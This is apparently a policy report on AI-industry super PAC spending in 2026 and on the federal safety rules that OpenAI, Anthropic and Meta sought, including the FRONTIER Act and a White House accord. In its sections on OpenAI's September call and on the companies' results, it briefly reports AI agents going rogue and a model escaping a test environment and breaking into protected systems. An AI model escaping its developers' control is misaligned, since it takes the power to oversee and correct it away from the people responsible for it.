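AI networks could report similar numbers. According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported by the summer had won their primaries, and only one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. The other two had not yet faced voters. Earlier in the year, the network had celebrated several primary wins and promised $1.5 million for three more Republicans. Fox News described their districts as reliably Republican, and Trump had already endorsed two of them.

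Public First's record is the clearest example of the problem with counting wins. CNBC reported that the group had supported candidates in 11 races and that all of them had won except Bores. That is a win rate of 91%, but more than half of the group's money went to Bores. Weighting each race by the money spent on it is less misleading, but it still doesn't show whether the money changed anything, because we don't know how the candidates would have done without it.

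Donors have reasons to spend money on candidates who would have won anyway. They can reward loyalty, earn some goodwill and advertise a high success rate, a strategy White calls "back the winners". The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donations buy access in an experiment with 191 congressional offices, published in 2016. A group asked for meetings and told some offices that the people attending were donors. Those offices were at least three times as likely as the others to offer a meeting with a member of Congress or a senior aide. The donors in the experiment had given directly to campaigns, which super PACs may not do, so the result supports the idea that money buys access but doesn't show that the AI industry's money did.

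There is better evidence on whether the ads themselves persuade people. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no persuasive effect in general elections, where most voters follow their party. They did find effects in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. This suggests that the $50.7 million the AI networks spent in primaries was more likely to matter than the few million they spent in the autumn.

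### What the ads were about

Most of the ads that AI money bought had little to do with AI. In the Illinois primaries in March, the AI and crypto industries' television ads and fliers only occasionally mentioned their technologies (Fortune, 2026). In the 2026 primaries generally, the AI groups' ads focused on immigration, Trump and health care, according to Particle News' *AI-backed PACs flood 2026 primaries with cash*. Viewers also couldn't tell who was paying from the name American Mission, the group behind most of the AI-related spending that the Texas Tribune (2026) examined in Texas congressional races.

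Running ads on issues other than AI makes sense for a super PAC that wants its candidate to win, but it weakens any claim to a mandate on AI policy. Voters who chose a candidate after seeing an ad about the border did not endorse a national framework for AI. The candidate still knows who paid for the ad, so the ads can give the industry influence over a legislator without persuading any voters about AI.

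Opponents readily mentioned AI. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats' campaigns used messages about holding technology companies to account, and put the spending at about $60 million by some estimates. It had found only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Buckhout's primary, and an ad in the general election then attacked her for having an AI super PAC's support.

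The Tech Oversight Project wants Democrats to keep using this message. Its count includes ads about data centres, electricity bills and billionaires as well as AI. Campaigns test messages before they pay to broadcast them, so the count is good evidence of what campaigns thought would work. It is weaker evidence that the message won seats, because Democrats were doing well anyway.

### Did the threat of spending deter legislators?

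A super PAC can influence a vote in Congress without winning any election, if members believe that opposing it will bring millions of dollars in attack ads. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* describes how the crypto industry provided the model in 2024, when its super PACs combined gifts to safe incumbents with expensive attacks on a few critics. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that year that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career".

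If the threat of attack ads works, the super PAC rarely has to run them, so it could have a lot of influence while spending little. That makes the theory hard to test, and a legislator who drops a bill to avoid the ads has good reason to give another explanation. Convincing evidence might come from former staff, or from a larger drop in AI bills sponsored by members in vulnerable seats than by those in safe seats after the attacks on Bores.

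The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that the spending didn't deter candidates. Lasher campaigned on AI safety in the same primary where Leading the Future was spending $8.2 million against Bores for supporting it. More than a hundred Democratic campaigns then attacked the technology industry. But challengers and candidates for an open seat had less to lose than a sitting member who wants a quiet career, so the spending could still have made members of Congress more cautious.

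Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treated the remark as an admission of failure. But Altman spoke a month before the vote, when OpenAI wanted distance from Leading the Future, and his remark did not account for bills that the spending may have kept legislators from introducing.

Brown's victory in Ohio also weakened the threat by showing that a candidate could survive $64 million in opposing spending. But most members of Congress are less well known than Brown, and a few million dollars in attack spending could still frighten somebody facing a primary. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million left, enough to repeat its campaign against Bores twice.

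## What did OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta ask Congress for after April?

In June, OpenAI asked Congress to require government testing of the most capable models, but not to let the government stop their release. That month, Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models, then in the autumn circulated a draft bill that would have made this power hard to use. Both companies wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Meta's requests on frontier safety are much less clear, because lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took.

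### OpenAI's June framework

The April blueprint left open who must act, when, and what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI answered some of these questions in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page paper dated 2 June. The day before, the White House had issued an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of new models before release.

Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states would pass similar laws first, and Congress would then adopt the common parts nationwide. OpenAI points to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as models. Once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, Congress would preempt state laws that cover the same risks. States would keep control of subjects such as youth protection, electricity and AI education.

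April's proposal for audits became three separate checks:

- **A yearly compliance audit.** Large frontier developers would hire an outside auditor to check whether they follow the safety rules, including their own published frameworks.
- **A government evaluation before release.** CAISI would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities and judge how well their safeguards work.
- **Periodic technical assessments.** Organisations certified by CAISI would examine developers between releases. They would look first at recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, and at powerful models that a company uses only internally.

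OpenAI narrowed its proposal for incident reporting. In April, it had included near misses, but in June it asked for reports of "critical safety incidents involving deployed models". A model's escape from a test environment before release would apparently not count.

In its June framework, OpenAI also took positions on subjects missing from the April list, including preemption, whistleblowers and liability. It said liability rules should not contain "blanket safe harbors". This was a real change from April, when OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for mass deaths (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI did not propose a legal standard or say who could sue. Containment playbooks and the "AI trust stack" made less progress, since OpenAI asked only that federal agencies study their feasibility and cost.

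### Testing without a veto

CAISI's role would be to evaluate models and recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded. The duty would begin only when CAISI had enough expertise and staff. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, a developer could release its model without penalty.

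Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI can test two models at a time. If Alder, the invented frontier developer, and three rivals submit models in the same week, two of the four could go on sale untested. OpenAI wants Congress to fund CAISI properly, which would make this less likely, but Congress often underfunds agencies it creates.

If CAISI did finish on time and found that Alder's model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, Alder would have to publish that finding. Few companies would want to release a model after such a report, and one that did would face lawsuits if somebody used it to cause harm. The publication requirement therefore puts some pressure on companies not to release dangerous models, especially if they have a reputation to protect. The pressure is weaker on a company that is short of money and about to lose its lead.

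Khan's (2026) commentary for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, shares OpenAI's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She found that OpenAI's proposals depend on tests and definitions that do not yet exist. OpenAI does not define "severe risk", and there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. CAISI would develop the measurements together with the companies it was measuring. Khan also questioned the need for a new industry of private assessors when there are only about five frontier labs, since government staff might do the job faster and more independently.

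Her most serious concern is that state rules could disappear before federal tests are ready to replace them, because Congress can override state laws in a day but building a capable testing body takes years. OpenAI's phrase "in place" leaves the timing unclear, since it could mean that Congress has passed the law or that CAISI is ready to do the work. Congress could solve the problem by delaying preemption until CAISI has started its evaluations.

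### What Altman told lawmakers that week

Altman was in Washington when OpenAI published the framework. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with his message, who said he urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before a release. He wanted them to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and more scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

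Stanciuc went too far in reading this as an argument for keeping government review voluntary, because OpenAI's framework, published the same week, asks for compulsory evaluations. The company objected to a compulsory pass mark. Its policy agenda of 3 June also says the federal framework "should require" CAISI to evaluate the most capable models (OpenAI, 2026). But the voluntary system would continue until CAISI was ready, and OpenAI set no date for that.

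By June 2026 Altman was asking Congress not to create an agency that could refuse or revoke licences, although he had asked the Senate for one in 2023.

OpenAI says publicly that it opposes a veto because it would slow releases and because several independent testers are better than a "single institutional gatekeeper". It also argues for releasing models in stages. These concerns are reasonable, since a slow regulator could keep useful defensive tools from hospitals and power companies. But OpenAI also earns more when it controls its own release dates, and a veto could cost it more than any other part of a testing law.

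### From June to September

On 15 July, Lehane argued that states should not run "highly technical reviews" that federal experts could do better, and he warned against "policy creep" in state laws. He called many provisions of a House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, "thoughtful and worthy of support". Politico wrote that OpenAI's push for federal legislation was failing and that Lehane's state campaign was its backup strategy.

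Two of OpenAI's agents then went rogue, which Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) says led the company to change its approach. It reports that Altman backed legislation to slow AI development when he visited Congress on 29 July. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026), which draws on several news reports, gives a more cautious account. Altman told reporters he was "certainly" supportive of legislation on AI and cybersecurity, but had not discussed specific bills. He thought the government should be able to test models with new levels of capability, but did not commit to compulsory vetting.

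That made him less definite than his company, which had asked for mandatory evaluations eight weeks earlier. He may have been avoiding committing to a particular bill. But a lawmaker who had read the June framework could reasonably have wondered how much OpenAI would do to get it passed.

Shortly before OpenAI released Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for hacking ability, Altman told Axios he had expected a basic federal framework from Congress after his 2023 testimony. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that he attributed the lack of one to the pace of the technology and lawmakers' fear of slowing innovation. The administration had reviewed Astra under a voluntary system that it did not plan to publish, and Altman said OpenAI "of course" took part.

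His explanation leaves out the industry's role. During those three years, OpenAI opposed a state safety bill and asked Congress for lighter regulation than Altman had first proposed.

### The September call

On 9 September, Lehane announced that OpenAI was pushing for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He promised the company would support serious bills even if they were "not exactly what we would have designed". *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026), a Reuters report, linked the call to the rogue agents and to fears that AI could speed up its own development.

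Lehane added two requests that address problems during development. The first would require companies to monitor their models for behaviour that violates people's intentions and to show that they have effective safeguards. The second would require them to notify an outside organisation promptly if a model breaks through its security during development or testing and gets into protected systems or confidential data. The June framework had asked for incident reports only on deployed models.

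Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, overstates one of OpenAI's requests by listing "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among its demands. Lehane described such a gate as a step OpenAI had adopted before using the Astra model more widely inside the company, but he didn't ask Congress to impose it on anyone. For pre-release testing, he referred Congress to the June framework, in which CAISI evaluates a model but can't block its release.

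Lehane also tried to answer the charge that safety rules protect large companies. He wanted the requirements to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and to exempt start-ups and researchers far behind it. He also did not want safety policy to become "open-weights policy by another name". He argued that most open models compete on cost and control, and noted that OpenAI had signed a letter supporting them.

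Five days later, Altman wrote on X that he welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI", but that OpenAI would not wait for Congress to pass legislation or for an antitrust exemption (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Dario Amodei had asked Washington for such an exemption so that companies could coordinate a slowdown. Altman had backed Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" two days before these posts.

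Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. The main change he described was that OpenAI now wrote "explicit safety cases", or arguments for why it is safe to proceed, before training runs that it expected to make its models much more capable. Most safety testing happens later, once a model exists. OpenAI can withdraw this promise, however, and it judges its own safety cases even though it loses business if it finds one unconvincing.

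### Do June and September conflict?

As written, the two sets of requests barely conflict. Both would make testing compulsory, and neither would give a federal body the power to block a release. The September post does not mention preemption, but it refers readers to the June framework, which includes a request for it. Lehane did become more open to new state laws. He warned of policy creep in July but in September endorsed four more California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse.

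OpenAI's statements may conflict over who decides when to stop. In June, the company said that developers "should remain responsible for deployment decisions". In September, Lehane wanted governments to establish "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. If those bars were legally binding, the government would have the kind of approval power that Altman had told Congress to reject; otherwise, they would only be advice.

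Lehane didn't say which he meant. OpenAI had left a similar question open in June, when it wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should not belong to "any one lab", yet it let each lab decide on its own releases. In September, OpenAI expressed more urgency and covered accidents during testing better, but it did not clearly change its position on the veto.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, eight days after the date on OpenAI's framework, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted independent safety tests for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and legal authority for the government to block or delay dangerous releases. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's vetoed 2024 bill, so it would cover more models. Anthropic also said that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal law was at least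 as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

Anthropic then turned these ideas into a confidential draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the labs and their models. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

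Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would give evaluators who found an imminent risk 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The 72 hours would start when they completed their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found such a risk on day 2 of a 30-day assessment could therefore wait until day 33 to report it.

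To block the model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model created a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Suppose an evaluator concludes that Alder's model could break into hospital networks, cause $400 million of damage and seriously injure 20 people. Commerce could not get a court order, because both numbers are too low. If the likely damage were $2 billion, Commerce could go to court but would have to make its own detailed case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order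 might harm Alder, its users and the public.

Bot Mutiny notes that none of the AI incidents disclosed that summer appears to have caused damage on this scale. But the threshold concerns what a model might do, so a small break-in could still support an order if it revealed a much larger danger.

### The criticism and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the House bill by Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim, who writes for Transformer, considered Anthropic's version much weaker. It would let evaluators certify themselves, without a licence or any federal standards. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

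Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. He also thought the draft would probably make a court order even harder to get, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Hashim added that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. With state laws preempted, only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter.

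Hashim did find that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on AI systems that escape control or automate AI research. The draft would also give the federal government a legal way to stop a release, which OpenAI's June framework would not. That advantage is smaller than it looks if Calvin is right about the powers the draft would take away.

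Anthropic initially defended the draft. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, then posted a longer reply, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, and that the text did not include everything the company would like.

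His reply gave ground on some points:

- **Preemption.** Anthropic would rewrite wording that was "not precise enough". States would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure that a lab can shut down its model.
- **Blocking a model.** Cimino defended going to court because the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, but did not promise a change.
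- **The threshold of harm.** Anthropic had copied the numbers from California law, and Cimino thought it was probably time to look at them again.

Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He argued that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He suspected Anthropic of putting its business interests first.

Anthropic had reason to fear that the government would shut down its models. That summer, after a series of hurried phone calls between officials and executives, export controls had forced two of its most advanced models offline. The draft would bar every other federal agency or officer from suspending a model. Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers, which is hard to reconcile with that wording. A revised draft would have to specify which powers remain.

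Ten days after the leak, Anthropic publicly filed for a stock-market listing. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the filing that some proposed US laws could nationalise frontier AI systems or require companies to shut them down. A court hearing before any shutdown would make the shares less risky for investors. It would also protect the public from an administration that used the shutdown power to punish a company it disliked, so Anthropic's public reason isn't just an excuse.

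### Meta and open-weight models

Meta's lobbying disclosures for spring 2026 list AI transparency but don't show whether the company wanted a disclosure law. Meta may have privately made requests as detailed as Anthropic's. The public knows about Anthropic's requests only because of a leak.

Meta's interest in preemption is easier to establish, since the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was one of its top priorities. On liability, Issue One says Meta tried to get immunity from child safety and privacy lawsuits added to the Kids Online Safety Act. That claim concerns social media at least as much as AI models, and it does not show what Meta thinks developers should owe victims of AI-assisted attacks.

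Meta has said most about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In a 2024 essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Mark Zuckerberg argued that closing American models would not keep them from China and would put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. He expected governments to conclude that supporting open models was in their interest. His July 2026 case for "personal superintelligence" also depended on wide access to AI.

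We can't tell from these public arguments which exemptions, if any, Meta requested in a bill. Zuckerberg also left himself room to change his position when he wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Meta has a commercial interest in giving its models away. Zuckerberg wrote in the 2024 essay that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing them for free did not undercut its revenue. Free models can undercut OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to theirs.

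Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a court order can't recall millions of downloaded copies. OpenAI's proposal to test models along with their safeguards would also be awkward for Meta, since anyone who downloads a model can try to remove the safeguards. An evaluator would have to decide whether to test the version Meta published or one an attacker might make from it.

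### The three companies compared

In this table, "unclear" means that Meta's disclosures and public arguments are not enough to determine its position. Meta may still have asked Congress for something.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Override state laws on the same frontier risks once a federal framework is in place | Override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports; wording under revision | Favoured the 2025 moratorium; later request unclear |
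| Testing before release | Compulsory CAISI evaluation once CAISI is ready; release allowed if it misses its deadline | Compulsory independent tests in its June proposal; periodic evaluations in the draft bill | Unclear |
| Power to block a model | None for CAISI | A court order, if the risk exceeds $1 billion or 50 deaths or serious injuries | Unclear |
| Liability | No blanket safe harbour; no standard proposed | State common law on liability stays | Reportedly sought immunity from some child-safety and privacy suits; frontier liability unclear |
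| Auditors | Yearly outside audits; CAISI certifies the technical assessors | Evaluators register and certify themselves; labs may pay them | Unclear |
| Smaller developers | Exempt if far from the frontier | Testing only above a computing threshold in its June proposal | Unclear |
| Open models | No special restrictions; frontier rules depend on capability | No complete ban; tighter controls on chips and distillation | Supports wide availability; legislative request unclear |

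OpenAI proposed stricter rules than Anthropic on who may assess a model, but looser ones on what can happen after an assessment. A law that combined OpenAI's certified assessors with a usable version of Anthropic's blocking power would be tougher than either company's proposal.

The companies' main positions, their public reasons and the interests they could serve are as follows.

| Position | Public reason | Commercial interest it could serve |
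|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: federal law replaces state frontier rules | Strong safeguards with regulatory certainty | One set of rules to follow; no tougher state laws |
| OpenAI: tests without a veto | Speed, and no single gatekeeper | Control over its own release dates |
| OpenAI: CAISI certifies assessors | Common standards and security for sensitive information | Fewer duplicate checks, run by a body it already works with |
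| OpenAI: no blanket safe harbour | Accountability for severe harms | Repairs its reputation after Illinois, at little cost until Congress sets a standard |
| OpenAI: lighter treatment of small developers and open models | Duties should match capabilities, and competition is good | Start-ups buy its models; weakens the charge that it wants to burden rivals |
| Anthropic: narrow preemption | A national policy stronger and broader than state laws | One set of rules to follow; no shutdown orders from states |
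| Anthropic: a court must approve any block | Guards a large power against abuse | Protection from another sudden shutdown |
| Anthropic: evaluators that labs can pay | Gives Commerce an independent assessment to take to court | Freedom to choose a cheap or lenient evaluator |
| Anthropic: state liability law stays | Companies remain answerable for harm | Little beyond its reputation, since it could face the lawsuits |
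| Anthropic: rules only above a computing threshold | Testing should cover the most powerful models | Exempts many of the start-ups that buy its models |
| Anthropic: tighter controls on chips and distillation | National security | Holds back cheaper competitors |
| Meta: wide availability of AI | Prevents control by a few companies and governments | Undercuts rivals that sell access to models |

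OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed rules that would let developers pay their own auditors or evaluators, though neither company advertised this. Under the June framework, a developer would "retain" its own compliance auditor, and under Anthropic's draft, a lab could pay its own evaluator. Neither company asked Congress to have the government assign auditors and pay them from a levy.

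## Did the companies get the federal rules they wanted?

They mostly did not. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither the testing law that OpenAI and Anthropic requested nor the preemption of state AI laws that both companies and Meta favoured in some form. The closest thing to a new federal safety rule for frontier models was an accord that the companies' leaders signed with President Trump in September, but it is voluntary and no agency enforces it.

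### The June order and the first House draft

Trump's June executive order on AI innovation and security set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Five leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the order added little to what they had already agreed to do.

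On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members of each party joined them. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. It defined these as foreseeable, material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of property damage. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also required audits twice a year.

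In exchange, states could not regulate AI development for three years, though they could still regulate how AI is used. Trahan's office said this would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. The office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call could not find anything in the bill that distinguished this from "preempted".

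Brad Carson, who leads Public First's Democratic super PAC and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake". That week his group was running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported.

The publication of OpenAI's framework did not produce the House draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft's file is time-stamped 9:26 a.m. on 2 June, the date of OpenAI's paper, and at 269 pages it is too long to have been written that morning. Khan notes that the framework, the draft and Altman's meetings with congressional leaders all came in the same week, which invites suspicion. OpenAI may have spoken to the sponsors earlier, and may even have written its paper with some idea of what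 they were planning.

### The FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925. It has three tiers of duties, which build on one another. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
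| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license verifiers, who would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, but the company would still choose its verifier.

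Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. This limit could attract firms to a new and risky business, but it would also remove one reason for them to be strict.

Alder, the invented frontier developer with $10 billion in annual sales, would probably fall into the top tier. Birch, the start-up with a small model, would have no duties. The thresholds work less well for a lab that has spent $9 billion on AI but has nothing to sell yet. It would have to publish reports on its models but would not need an audit, because the top tier requires revenue as well as spending. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

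The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer was using it only internally. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at the Commerce Department, but could not challenge the order in court until the order became final, except on constitutional grounds. Each day of violation could cost $10 million, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

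OpenAI had asked Congress in June not to give CAISI any power to block a release. Anthropic's draft that autumn would have required the government to win in court before blocking one. The FRONTIER Act is tougher than either on this point, but it would also make an emergency order the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit is valuable to developers because the government had held up models from both Anthropic and OpenAI that summer.

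The bill would preempt less state law than the June draft, but it drops the draft's three-year limit on preemption. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. They could keep their laws on children, consumer protection and the use of AI. Trahan's office says the clause on new obligations is aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" might seem to exempt laws already in force.

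The timetable also leaves a gap. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and arrange their first audit, but the preemption clause would take effect immediately. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its own framework requirement that day, a year before the federal one applied. Khan had warned of such a gap when OpenAI published its June framework. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties, but only after those duties took effect.

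In mid-September Lehane told a roundtable of lawmakers that OpenAI supported part of the bill, its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind. OpenAI had already asked for yearly outside audits in June, but its support for them in an actual bill was new. By October Anthropic was circulating a draft of its own.

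In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none had reached the House floor. The House did pass a data-centre bill on 16 September, according to the Associated Press. It would require state utility regulators to consider a policy of charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need, but not to adopt it. The policy is close to the "pay their own way" idea in OpenAI's April blueprint.

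### The Senate talks and two blocked bills

Members of both parties on the Senate Commerce Committee were negotiating separately. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) called OpenAI the most supportive of these talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical and said the result might let the industry police itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson was talking about a "partnership" with AI companies.

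OpenAI's support for the talks is awkward for its public position, because Lehane had called for mandatory national regulation five days before that report. The company may have thought that Congress could pass only a modest bipartisan bill. Its critics could reply that it was backing the weakest text on offer. Either way, OpenAI didn't get a law, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled by the end of the month.

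They also report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Fast-tracking a bill normally requires unanimous consent, so a single senator can block it. After the objections, the bills still had to go through the ordinary process of committee work, debate and a possible filibuster. We can't tell from these objections how many senators would have voted for the bills.

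### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The document is two pages long, and one of them is for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

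- Internal controls would monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- A separate internal team would check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

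The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord leaves open whether these steps will later become law. Neither Mascellino nor NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports a deadline, a duty to publish the audits, or a penalty for a company that stops doing them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said he would name about ten people to a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and would pick somebody to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. Ten days earlier he had promised an "AI Force" and an AI czar. A presidential committee can ask questions and embarrass a company, but it cannot fine one or demand its test results unless Congress gives it that power. Signers perhaps face one legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the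 public and might bring a case against one that advertised audits it had not carried out.

NPR reported that some of the companies were already taking these steps in some form or had promised to. The first two layers rely on executives listening to their own staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned of poor supervision of model tests, and that executives had put the release schedule first. A board committee could have helped if those warnings had reached it.

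Meta's position on outside audits was unclear before the accord. Mark Zuckerberg has now accepted them in principle, at least when they are voluntary and Meta can choose the auditor.

The signers disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

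### Did the companies cause these results?

The last column of this table gives explanations that do not depend on company influence.

| Request | Position in December 2026 | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state frontier rules (OpenAI, Anthropic) | In both House texts; not law | The White House asked for preemption in March; the sponsors wanted one national standard |
| Compulsory CAISI tests before release (OpenAI) | Voluntary reviews only | Trump opposed new restrictions |
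| No federal power to block a release (OpenAI) | No new power; the FRONTIER Act would create one | Congress was deadlocked |
| Legal power to block dangerous models (Anthropic) | In the FRONTIER Act; not law | A model escaped from a test environment in July |
| Outside audits (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Voluntary under the accord; compulsory in the FRONTIER Act | Illinois had already required them |
| Lighter duties for small developers (OpenAI, Anthropic) | In the FRONTIER Act; not law | California's law did the same; a Republican sponsor wanted to protect start-ups |
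| Tighter chip controls (Anthropic) | New Commerce rule; lawmakers wanted more in the defence bill | A scandal at Nvidia |

The accord looks like the strongest evidence of industry influence, because the executives were in the room and accepted terms that placed little burden on them. But Trump had his own reasons to prefer self-policing. In March, before OpenAI published its blueprint, the White House had recommended "industry-led standards" and no new AI regulator, and on the morning of the signing Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. Two of the companies involved had also publicly asked for more regulation than he offered, though a company can ask for a law that it doesn't expect to get.

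The similarities between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft are limited evidence that Anthropic wrote part of the bill. Both use a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, give an outside assessor 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and would preempt state rules on the same three subjects. But the bill was public almost three months before the leak, so Anthropic could have copied it, and the company says it took the threshold from California law.

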